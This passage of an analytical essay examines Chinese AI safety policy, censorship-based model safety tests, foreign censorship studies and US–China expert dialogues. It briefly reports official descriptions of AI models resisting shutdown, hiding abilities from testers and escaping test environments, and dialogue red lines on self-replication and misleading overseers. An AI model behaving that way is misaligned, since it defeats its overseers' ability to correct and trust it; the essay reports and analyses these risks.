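| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Open-weight models, falling demand for labour, knowledge useful for weapons, a system for grading risks | Asks for human control at critical stages and for emergency shut-off mechanisms |
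| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | AI agents, robots and automated cyberattacks | Describes models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of test environments |

In version 3.0, TC260 also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people may fail to predict or control how fast and in what direction it develops. It calls for research into shared principles for dealing with catastrophic risks. It criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safeguards. It also criticises open models, because users can remove the safeguards and developers can't repair every copy.

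The framework isn't law, but companies have reason to follow it. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, says regulators may use it as a benchmark (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026).

The word "control" is nearly as ambiguous as anquan. In July 2026 Xi made his first known public reference to loss of control over AI specifically, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*. She isn't sure he meant the same thing by it as foreign safety researchers do. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theoretical journal suggested a broader idea, which includes preserving human judgement and power. Officials can also use "controllable" to mean politically controlled, or free of foreign technology.

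Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, reads the framework more as foreign researchers would. He wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy, including AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory, quoted in China Daily, described the framework's purpose as protecting national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. He apparently saw no conflict between these aims, but a researcher who considers the pursuit of "social stability" one of the dangers would have trouble framing their work in those terms.

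### How a model passes the safety test

The rules companies must satisfy before launching a model are mostly about content. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce material that incites subversion, promotes separatism or harms the nation's image. So when TC260 warns in its framework that attackers may get a model to produce "illegal information", the phrase covers some political opinions as well as instructions for making explosives.

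A national standard that took effect in November 2025 turns the measures into numbers. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party’s AI*, a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), list its main thresholds:

- Developers must reject a source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or undesirable.
- They need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 official risks.
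- In a random test of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should refuse, such as those that breach core socialist values.
- It must refuse fewer than 5% of the questions that it should answer, such as neutral ones about culture or history.

The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company must pass the regulator's assessment to offer its model to the public. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

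In 2024, a Fudan University laboratory and a state standards institute published sample questions for checking models against these requirements. The questions they list as violations of socialist values include how to plan a peaceful demonstration and how citizens can criticise government policy without breaking the law. China Media Project reports that other samples treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

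Suppose 300 of the 1,000 test questions are political ones that the model should refuse. A model that answers them all frankly fails, because it can score at most 70%. If it instead refuses all 300 but gives unacceptable answers to 90 of the other 700, it scores 91% and passes this part of the test.

A researcher who uses this scoring system therefore can't report censorship as a harm, because each refusal of a forbidden question raises the model's safety score. To do so, they would have to invent a different measure and explain why the official one is wrong, which would turn a technical paper into criticism of their own government.

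Because the national standard limits unnecessary refusals to 5%, a Chinese researcher could cite it when reporting that a model refuses too many harmless questions, such as questions about a Ming dynasty poet. The standard presumably requires models to refuse questions about the Tiananmen massacre, so a researcher could not use it to criticize those refusals.

China Media Project asked Zhipu's GLM-4.5 a question from the sample set, about democratisation in Taiwan. The model replied that "there is no such thing as a 'democratization process' in Taiwan". This is false, since Taiwan moved from martial law to free presidential elections between 1987 and 1996, but a false answer can still suit the official test.

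### Foreign tests of political censorship

Researchers outside mainland China have measured what the official tests count as success. Jennifer Pan of Stanford, who also worked on the study of deleted posts with King, and Xu Xu of Princeton put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. They took the subjects from events that censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. Each model faced every question in 100 separate conversations. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, report these refusal rates for questions in Chinese:

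| Model | Refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (China) | About 36% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 10% |
| Five American models | 0–2.8% |

Users can notice a refusal more easily than a false answer. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. BaiChuan refused most often but had one of the lowest rates of complete inaccuracy, so ranking the models by refusals would give a different order from ranking them by inaccuracy.

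Pan and Xu tested some innocent explanations. If Chinese training data were the whole cause, asking in English should have removed most of the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models, but the language of the question mattered much less than the model's country of origin. If the Chinese models were just worse, they should also have done badly on 30 less sensitive questions, but the gap on those was much smaller. The Chinese model that refused least, ChatGLM, was tested in a version released before the 2023 measures took effect.

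Pan and Xu still don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals. Asking 100 times gives a precise figure for each model, but they tested only four Chinese models, three of them from 2023. A single early release can differ from later ones for many reasons. The results are also weak evidence of how often the newest Chinese models refuse.

ASPI tested whether models also censor images. Ryan and colleagues showed six models images related to 12 sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the Hong Kong protests, and asked what the images meant. They ran two Chinese models through the developers' services outside China and also through American hosting companies.

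On Alibaba's international service, its Qwen model answered fewer than 30% of the prompts with sensitive images. An American-hosted copy answered 98% of such prompts in English, 80% in simplified Chinese and 65% in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Much of the censorship therefore seems to come from filters around the model, and some from the model itself. Foreign testers who download the weights may see much less censorship than ordinary users do.

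Alibaba's service also refused 15% of the comparison prompts, which were mainly about foreign protests such as Black Lives Matter marches. The American-hosted copy answered all of them. If the 5% limit applied to pictures, the service would have failed, so a researcher in Shanghai could probably report this result as excessive refusal.

American models can have this problem too. Ryan and colleagues found signs that ChatGPT also moderated its descriptions, while Google's Gemini was the most open. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports evidence of censorship bias in every model it tested. One source of the bias is training data, because the Chinese text that all developers use includes censored websites and state media. Fortune (2026) points out that the evidence doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American models.

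Chinese researchers' silence about censorship has kept relatively little from the rest of the world, because anyone can query a chatbot. But outsiders can't see the arguments inside companies over what to block. Some Chinese engineers have described the work of blocking content to the Chinese-language outlet Initium Media, comparing it to Whac-a-Mole because users keep inventing new euphemisms. They spoke anonymously, which suggests they saw some risk, though it may have been the risk of losing their jobs for breaching confidentiality.

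### Police, courts and prisons

Foreigners can't download the systems that Chinese police and courts use. ASPI pieced together its account from procurement documents, state media and official announcements, many of which present the systems as achievements.

A town in Shanghai's Pudong district commissioned a platform that watches camera feeds for illegal parking and raises an alarm when crowds gather. Police in Weiyuan County, Gansu, announced that they use DeepSeek's model to analyse suspects' movements. A prison in Guangzhou introduced a facial-recognition roll call that flagged prisoners who seemed angry, and the prison sent a psychologist to see them. Prison authorities in Fujian said they were using DeepSeek to predict how prisoners would develop.

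Shanghai's prosecutors use the 206 System, built by iFlyTek, to help decide whether to arrest suspects or grant bail. Two academics with inside access found that it weighs more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. They also found that prosecutors told defendants what the system had recommended but not its data, methods or accuracy. A newer Shanghai system prompts prosecutors to explain why and complete an approval form if they want to be more lenient than it recommends.

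Since 2022 the Supreme People's Court has insisted that AI may assist judges but never decide cases. Shanghai's prosecutors can also disagree with the software, but a busy official who must fill in a form each time may disagree less often than the evidence warrants.

ASPI's sources are better evidence of what officials want than of how well the systems work. Vendors and police forces have reason to exaggerate, and Ryan and colleagues themselves think generative AI's role in urban surveillance is at an early stage. The most useful missing figures would be error rates, such as how many of the people the 206 System rated as dangerous then committed no crime.

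Scholars in China do write about such systems. Some of the work is purely technical. For example, researchers at Zhejiang Police College and a prison in Jilin have written papers on reading prisoners' emotions. Their work improves the state's tools, but they don't judge how the state should use them.

Legal scholars raise objections within official bounds. In 2018 Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned in a law journal that if AI did more than assist judges, it could change the nature of judicial power. The Supreme People's Court later took a similar position. Another Chinese scholar, whom ASPI cites, pointed out that companies may treat the algorithms they sell to courts as trade secrets. This procedural argument lets an author defend a defendant's right to information without accusing the Party of wanting unfair trials.

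Writers can also discuss the same problems through foreign examples. Jiang Su of Peking University wrote a 2020 article on algorithms in criminal justice that starts from the case of Eric Loomis, an American who challenged a court's use of software to assess his risk of reoffending. A Chinese reader can apply the arguments to criminal justice in Shanghai. But Jiang may not have intended this, and may have chosen the case because it is well known to lawyers internationally and the American court published its reasoning.

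Companies are also easier to challenge than the police. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law professor in Hangzhou, sued a safari park that had begun requiring season-ticket holders to use facial recognition. He won a small sum, and the courts ordered the park to delete his data. The case drew national attention to facial recognition without challenging any government agency.

Lao Dongyan openly criticized the national internet ID by comparing it to a monitoring device, and censors removed the comparison. All these authors are lawyers, so their work is weak evidence of what an AI engineer would risk by writing about predictive policing.

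Military AI is open to some public discussion in China. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for a 2024 report and found defence experts writing frankly about the technical obstacles facing China's armed forces. But these experts want the forces to become stronger. Calling a weapon unreliable can still help the army, unlike arguing that the army shouldn't have it.

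### Protests by AI company staff

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. It is unclear whether any of them worked for a Chinese company or how AI staff in China received the letter.

Even if no Chinese employees had signed the letter, fear would be only one possible explanation. The letter was addressed to the US government, and an engineer at Alibaba may see no point in petitioning a foreign one. Signing could also be dangerous, even if Chinese officials agreed with the letter's warnings, because the engineer would be asking a rival state to help slow a technology that the Chinese government considers strategic.

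Chinese state media's response to a later appeal is easier to trace. In September, China Central Television asked Wen about an American technology executive who had called for slower AI development and described China's progress as a threat to US security. Wen called this view one-sided, according to the interview reposted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He denied that Chinese progress endangers Americans but didn't discuss whether slower development would be safer. China Daily left the exchange out of its English excerpts, perhaps only to save space.

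Chinese media do report some disagreements inside AI companies. In January 2026 they described one at Alibaba, where technical staff wanted to release model weights in full and managers cared more about revenue from paid access. The dispute was about business strategy, and both positions were politically acceptable.

Protests against a company's work for its own government are a harder test. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The Chinese equivalent would be a petition by Baidu staff against the Pudong platform, which Baidu built. The staff would be acting collectively to criticise a public security tool, so by King and colleagues' account the petition should be much more dangerous than one professor's article about it.

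### Do Western researchers neglect their own governments?

A Chinese researcher could reply that Western safety papers rarely discuss how Western governments use AI either. This is a fair point about technical papers. A London paper on jailbreaks seldom mentions British police, and nobody takes the omission as a sign of fear, so the omission of Chinese police from a similar Shanghai paper is not evidence of fear either.

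Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that predictive policing, automated welfare decisions and biased content moderation have harmed people in democracies. They argue that this harm usually results from neglect, whereas in China it is deliberate. But intent is hard to prove, and the distinction doesn't fit every Chinese system. A Chinese court that uses AI to clear a backlog of traffic cases may have the same motives as a court in Brazil, where courts have developed or adopted more than 140 AI programs.

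Comparing what outsiders can find out is more informative. The company that made COMPAS, the software in the Loomis case, also kept its method secret, and in 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to keep using the software with warnings about its limits. American defendants did not obviously have more access to the algorithm than defendants in Shanghai did.

But that same year journalists at ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county, and checked who was later charged with new crimes. Among those who weren't charged, the software had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company disputed the analysis, and statisticians are still arguing about which measure of fairness is right, which they can do because the scores are public. To repeat the study on the 206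 System, a Chinese team would need Shanghai's records and permission to publish the result.

The reply is stronger for military and intelligence systems, which Western governments also keep secret. But an American researcher could still publish an article calling for a spy agency to stop using AI, as long as it contained no secrets.

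## Records of unofficial dialogues

Chinese scientists and former officials also write statements about AI with foreigners, at meetings whose discussions stay private. The statements contain detailed warnings about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but almost nothing about how governments use AI against their own citizens. Either fear or the narrow purpose of the meetings could explain that gap, though many signatories have little to fear from Beijing.

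### How a Track II dialogue works

A Track II dialogue is an unofficial meeting of experts and former officials from different countries. It becomes a Track 1.5 dialogue when serving officials also attend. Participants speak for themselves, though some have close ties to their governments and can pass on what they hear.

The organisers decide whom to invite, but others can stop a guest from coming. An employer may refuse permission, the host country may deny a visa, and some Chinese AI staff reportedly need official approval to travel. Outsiders can't tell whether the organisers invited somebody more critical who couldn't come.

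The discussions are usually off the record. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) advise organisers to adopt the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they learn but may not reveal who said it. They wrote this guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, and based it on past meetings between rival countries, handbooks on conflict resolution and their own judgement. They admit they had little experience of AI safety dialogues at the time. Heide now runs the Safe AI Forum, which organises the best-known series of these dialogues.

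Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award in computing, launched the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. IDAIS says it takes no money from companies' AI labs. In Venice in 2024, the scientists spent the first day in discussion, wrote a statement based on it, and presented the statement to policymakers the next day. In Beijing and Shanghai, they presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. The participants in London drafted and signed theirs within three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

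All signatories must accept the text, and the organisers don't publish drafts, so outsiders never learn which sentences a few exposed people may have kept out. Even if no one is afraid, people who are about to hand a statement to Chinese officials have a reason to make it acceptable to them, since they may want the officials to act on it.

Other dialogues publish records without individual signatures. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of their talks on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025. The National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) names both delegations and sets out what "both sides" agreed, but nobody signed it individually. CISS, the security centre at Tsinghua, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation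 in Geneva, held four meetings of Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. Their summary, CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), names no participants.

CISS also holds talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The talks have produced a glossary of AI terms. A glossary can prevent misunderstandings, and Guest and colleagues report that one seems to have helped American and Chinese experts cooperate on nuclear security. But agreeing on definitions doesn't commit anyone to a policy, so the AI glossary is poor evidence of what the participants think their governments should do.

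### What the participants agreed on

The table compares the five IDAIS statements with the US–China agreement and the China–Europe summary. A dash means the topic is absent from the text or, for Shanghai, from the organisers' summary of it.

| Topic | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | London 2026 | US–China 2025 | China–Europe 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | Yes | Briefly | Briefly |
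| Deception by AI | — | Yes | By reference to Beijing | Yes | — | — | — |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Briefly | Yes | Only human control of military AI |
| Nuclear command | — | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Military use by states | — | Only weapons of mass destruction | — | — | — | Only cyberattacks | Yes |
| Surveillance of citizens | — | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Censorship | — | — | — | — | — | — | — |
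| Human rights | — | — | — | — | Only user privacy | Only data privacy | — |

The agreement on misuse and loss of control goes well beyond general expressions of concern. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Beijing signatories listed five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
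- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines

They wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross these lines. They also proposed that a country's access to world markets depend on an international audit of its AI regulations. In China's case, foreigners would help judge whether the Cyberspace Administration's rules are good enough. A Chinese professor who wrote that those rules are inadequate would be taking a risk, but 13 people from Chinese institutions signed a proposal to have every country's rules audited.

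The Venice signatories went into more detail about how to check developers' claims. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they asked for independent audits before a powerful model's release, with access to the developer's staff and records. They also wanted states to be able to verify one another's safety claims. They suggested that engineers should have a personal duty to protect the public, as doctors and lawyers do. An engineer with that duty might have to contradict an employer, so the Chinese signatories were willing to support, at least in principle, a kind of dissent that is hard to find in reports from Chinese companies.

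The warnings have become more urgent. At Oxford in 2023, the signatories described a serious risk that future systems may escape human control (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). By the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, they believed that some existing systems had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

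The London statement of April 2026 is the most specific about misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full text in English and Chinese. The signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They called for legally binding thresholds at which a developer would have to test a model before release and perhaps delay its release. They also called for identity checks on users of the most dangerous models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

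They also described safeguards on open-weight models as fragile and easy to bypass, and recommended filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. Yao and Zhang signed this advice even though it is inconvenient for Chinese companies, which have released many of the best open-weight models. Signing probably wasn't very risky, since Chinese scholars were already debating restrictions on open release at home, but it's hard to dismiss as a defence of national industry.

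The US–China agreement is less technical, but the delegates wanted leading labs and safety experts to hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control, protected from "bilateral pressures". They also proposed that neither country attack the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure.

The Chinese and European experts concentrated on war. In one scenario, military software misidentifies a civilian ship, and the coastguards and navies involved have no agreed way to resolve the error before it escalates. In another, an AI-enabled weapon in a conflict zone has unintended consequences, and the experts discussed whether the algorithm, the operator or the commander is responsible. They recommended slowing down automated decisions enough for people to intervene. The scenarios name no country, which makes it easier for participants to discuss them without criticising their own side's forces,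 whether the Chinese navy or NATO.

### Reading the Chinese versions

Differences between the English and Chinese texts might show where political pressure affected the wording. According to the English version of the Oxford statement, AI that follows its designers' wishes could still "destabilize or disempower existing institutions". The Chinese version uses "social mechanisms" (社会机制) instead of "institutions". A suspicious reader might conclude that the translator wanted to avoid suggesting that AI could weaken the Party.

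The London statement is a reason to be careful with such conclusions. In the English version, its signatories say that trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake, while in the Chinese version they say hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Nobody has an obvious political motive for making the money smaller and the death toll larger, so the discrepancy looks like ordinary carelessness. The change at Oxford might be carelessness too.

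The English and Chinese versions of the London statement define "non-state actors" differently, and this difference matters more. The English definition covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, while the Chinese one covers people who act without a government's authorisation. A private company that hacks foreign targets for a security ministry could fall under the English definition but probably not the Chinese one. The difference may again be a translator's attempt at clarity. Both versions leave out cyberattacks that states carry out themselves.

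### Who signed

The counts for the first four IDAIS meetings come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Its lists differ slightly from others the organisers have published, so any of these counts may be off by one or two.

| Dialogue | People named | From Chinese institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford 2023 | 19 signatories | 4 |
| Beijing 2024 | 24 signatories | 13 |
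| Venice 2024 | 31 signatories | 11 |
| Shanghai 2025 | 32 signatories | 15 |
| London 2026 | Signatories include Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang | At least 2 |
| US–China 2025 | About 24 delegates, without signatures | About 16 |
| China–Europe 2026 | Nobody | Unknown |

The Chinese signatories include heads of state-backed laboratories, company executives and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who founded CISS. Pan Xudong, whose team at Fudan University published the claims about self-replicating AI, signed the Shanghai statement. So did two people from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Later that year, CAICT described loss of control as unlikely in the near term. The positions are compatible, because a model can resist control in a test without being able to escape from a company. Still, the two CAICT signatories were evidently free to sign a more alarming description than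 their employer's.

The Oxford statement has only four Chinese signatories, yet it is no bolder than the others. This is some evidence that Chinese signatories are not the reason the texts leave out repression, but it is weak, since a single person can veto a sentence.

Job titles can also hide how close someone is to a government. The US–China agreement lists Dennis Blair, who led the American side, as a visiting professor at the University of North Carolina. He is also a retired admiral who ran the US intelligence community in 2009 and 2010. Readers who discount Chinese delegates' statements because of their official connections would need to check the Americans' careers too to apply the same standard to both sides.

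### Why repression is missing

A topic can be missing from all seven texts even if the Chinese participants were free to discuss it. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden publicly agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A Chinese scientist could safely have repeated this at any later meeting, yet none of the later texts mentions it. The participants presumably thought the subject belonged elsewhere or that their governments had dealt with it.

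Agendas are narrow partly by design. Guest and colleagues recommend focusing on accidents that threaten everyone and avoiding military uses of AI, because participants who discuss national security are encouraged to think about beating each other. They also suggest setting aside broader disagreements about the United States and China, though they call this a difficult trade-off because those questions matter. An organiser who follows this advice will leave human rights off the agenda before any Chinese guest agrees to attend.

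Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, give another reason to be selective. Participants might reveal how to build more dangerous systems, or how capable their country's systems already are. If an American expert explained that the AI running a power grid is easy to confuse, a rival would know what to attack. Guest and Williams therefore favour topics such as testing methods, red lines and lessons from regulation, which are close to those in the IDAIS statements. Experts from both countries who followed this advice would keep quiet about their own government's military weaknesses for security reasons rather than out of fear of Beijing.

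The case of Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief, supports the agenda explanation. She isn't known for being afraid to raise human rights, yet she signed the Venice statement, which doesn't mention them. However, she joined the meeting on its second day, after the scientists had discussed the main points. In March 2026 she signed a very different text, *各国政府必须立即采取行动，为公共利益管理人工智能* (2026) ("Governments must act now to manage AI in the public interest"), by The Elders, a group of former leaders. The signatories warn that AI is enabling mass surveillance, discrimination and the erosion of civil liberties, and that armed forces have put commercial AI into weapons too early.

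Bengio and Russell also signed this declaration, as did Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had signed three IDAIS statements. A prominent scientist at a Chinese state institution can therefore publicly condemn mass surveillance, at least in general terms. The declaration names no country, and much of it concerns companies that put profit before safety, a complaint that Beijing also makes. Zeng was the only one of the 16 signatories from a Chinese institution, so his example doesn't show that the other Chinese participants in IDAIS would have signed. It does make it more likely that some mention of surveillance would have been possible.

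The US–China delegates were willing to criticise their governments on a different subject, economic policy. The Chinese side acknowledged that China's restrictions on rare earth exports could cost it market share, and the American side acknowledged that the restrictions were hurting US semiconductor and defence industries. They jointly complained that governments don't always understand the supply chains they disrupt. The criticism was mild and balanced between the two countries, but the Chinese delegates made it under their own names in a document published abroad.

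The delegates were less forthcoming about anquan. They noted that the Chinese word doesn't match American ideas of "AI security" and explained that the American term covers weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control. They didn't explain what the Chinese term covers that the American one doesn't, although anyone familiar with China's standards could have said that it includes political content. Fear is a plausible reason for the omission. Politeness is another, since the American delegates could have insisted on an explanation and apparently didn't.

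The biggest omission is that none of the texts deals with what should happen if a government abuses the powers they recommend. The IDAIS statements call for governments to register powerful models, monitor data centres and have the means to stop a dangerous system from spreading. The London statement adds identity checks, monitoring of users and cooperation with Interpol, and calls for "appropriate safeguards for user privacy". These measures could help prevent a biological attack, but a government could also use them to find out who has been asking a chatbot about a banned protest. Several authoritarian governments, including China's, have already used Interpol notices to pursue critics abroad.

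The Beijing red line on power-seeking forbids AI systems from seeking power for themselves, but it doesn't cover officials who use obedient AI systems to make themselves impossible to remove. The China–Europe summary lists the growing role of private companies as a challenge, partly because it may weaken direct state control of important technology. A reader in Shanghai might worry more that the state has too much control of it.

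Western researchers make these arguments elsewhere, but the records lack what Chinese experts know about how registration and monitoring work in a country that already has them. Someone who helped design China's filing system for AI models could explain how often officials use it to stop dangerous software and how often they use it to suppress political content. Such a person might attend these dialogues, but no published text contains that information.

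### What anonymity can and can't protect

Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers consider withholding participants' names from the public. Secrecy can protect participants from accusations that they are helping an enemy, and stop one controversial participant from discrediting the others. But publishing names makes a warning more credible and can give participants influence. As a compromise, Guest and colleagues propose publishing some names and saying that others have been left out.

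None of this would hide a Chinese participant from the Chinese government. Guest and colleagues believe that keeping names from governments would be neither possible nor desirable. Even if officials didn't know what a participant had said, they could ask when the participant returned. The Chatham House rule protects scientists from newspapers and angry strangers online much better than from their own university's Party committee.

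A partial list might draw attention to the people left off it. If a meeting has ten Chinese guests and the organisers name seven, officials who know all ten can see which three asked for privacy, and may wonder why. It would be safer to name nobody, as in the China–Europe summary, but then readers can't tell whether the people who agreed on the danger of military AI had relevant expertise.

Secrecy can also reduce public trust in a meeting. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. Paul Berg, the main organiser, thought that inviting journalists had made the recommendations more legitimate, because people couldn't dismiss them as the work of a secretive club. Guest and colleagues think this legitimacy usually matters less than letting participants speak freely.

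They do recommend considering a public summary, or readout. If American and Chinese experts publicly state a shared concern, each country has less reason to assume that the other will ignore the danger. But readouts can be too vague to help. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who often warns about loss of control, met a member of China's Politburo and a vice minister of science around the time of the Shanghai dialogue. As Concordia AI points out, the official readouts don't specify which AI risks he discussed with them.

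The China–Europe organisers want to invite defence and foreign ministry officials as observers. This would give the experts a better chance of influencing policy, but officials would also be present when Chinese participants decide whether to mention a weakness in a Chinese system.

### Can foreigners trust participants close to the government?

Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties than American participants on average, and warn that these ties may limit what the Chinese participants can say. CISS, for instance, does research for the foreign ministry and other ministries and also holds talks with Americans and Europeans. A foreign participant can't easily tell whether a CISS scholar is expressing a personal opinion, testing an official idea or avoiding trouble.

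In February 2025, Fu Ying argued in the *South China Morning Post* that open-source AI has safety advantages because outsiders can find its faults, and she challenged Bengio's warnings about releasing powerful models. She may well be right about finding faults. But her conclusion also suits a government whose companies depend on open release, and readers can't tell from the article how much that interest influenced her.

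Excluding such people would defeat much of the purpose of the meetings. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who has signed several IDAIS statements, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. A critic with no official contacts might speak more frankly, but would be less likely to get a red line into Chinese policy. Some participants with official connections also give alarming warnings about AI in China. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao warned that AI amounted to a new species far more powerful than humans, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

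Yao's official ties are therefore a weak reason to doubt his warnings about loss of control, because they contradict the comfortable view that the government can manage AI while promoting it. Such ties matter much more when a scholar defends a Chinese policy.

### How CnAISDA came about

The history of CnAISDA, the network that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes, suggests that the dialogues have had some effect. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) reconstruct that history in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents. Guest also co-wrote the guides for organisers, so the paper isn't an entirely independent judgement of whether dialogues are useful.

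After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, a group of Chinese experts with government connections wanted China to have one too. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. In July, the Party's leadership set a goal of building a system to supervise AI safety. Institutions in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and some had websites that presented them as the Chinese institute. In February 2025, Fu Ying announced in Paris a network that included many of the leading candidates, so that the government didn't have to choose one.

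In mid-2025 CnAISDA had no separate staff or budget that Singer and colleagues could identify, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. Unlike the British institute, it showed few signs of testing models itself. Fu said it had government support, and an official of China's main economic planning agency confirmed this in July 2025. Its exact relationship with the government remained unclear, so outsiders have to judge what it is allowed to say from what it has published.

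The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris borrows from the IDAIS statements. Its opening refers to countries' willingness to cooperate on AI safety and governance "despite geopolitical tensions", in a sentence very similar to one in the Venice statement. It also calls for red lines, early warning thresholds, and ways to stop dangerous models from spreading. Some of the same people were involved in both, and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted both the Paris launch and the Shanghai dialogue.

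CnAISDA's document does not call for independent audits of developers, a link between safety rules and market access, or a personal duty for engineers, although Chinese experts had signed all of these proposals at the dialogues. When they wrote on behalf of a body with government support, they kept the warnings about catastrophe and dropped the measures that would let outsiders check on Chinese companies and regulators. The document is short and was meant to attract partners, so they may have left out the details for diplomatic reasons. But the omissions suggest that Chinese experts can propose more as individuals among foreigners than as China's representatives.

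The one passage about speech points towards more control. In the English version, CnAISDA supports joint efforts against "the manipulation of public opinion and disinformation", while the Chinese version mentions only making and spreading false information. Either wording could cover a fake video of a politician. But Chinese authorities have punished people for spreading "rumours" that turned out to be true, including doctors who warned colleagues about the new coronavirus in Wuhan, and the document doesn't specify who would decide what is false.

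### Soviet scientists at Pugwash

Guest and colleagues considered the Pugwash conferences the most relevant to AI of the past meetings they studied. At these conferences, scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain discussed nuclear arms control. The series grew out of a manifesto that Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell signed in 1955, and began in a Canadian fishing village in 1957.

The Soviet Academy of Sciences chose the Soviet delegates, who generally supported official positions and had closer ties to their government than the Americans did to theirs. Historians whom Guest and colleagues cite conclude that the delegates never fully put nationality aside, although the organisers liked to think that scientists could. Much of Pugwash's money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans considered too friendly to communism, and the Johnson administration kept its distance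 from Pugwash for fear of political attacks.

The meetings still helped spread ideas. In 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations that could detect underground nuclear tests without foreign inspectors travelling around the Soviet Union. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to John F. Kennedy that December. But the two sides couldn't agree on inspections, and their 1963 treaty left underground tests legal.

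At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, two American scientists argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Many of the Soviet delegates, whose government was building such defences, found this argument perverse. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to limit them. Some historians give the scientists part of the credit, though the cost of the defences and doubts about whether they would work also mattered.

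The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov also came to oppose missile defences, and in 1967 he tried and failed to publish an article about them. The following year he included the argument in an essay that also attacked Soviet censorship and called for intellectual freedom. After the essay appeared abroad, the authorities barred him from secret weapons work. By 1972 the Soviet government had accepted limits on missile defences, but it still didn't allow its citizens to publish what Sakharov had written about censorship.

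## What international risk assessments contain and leave out

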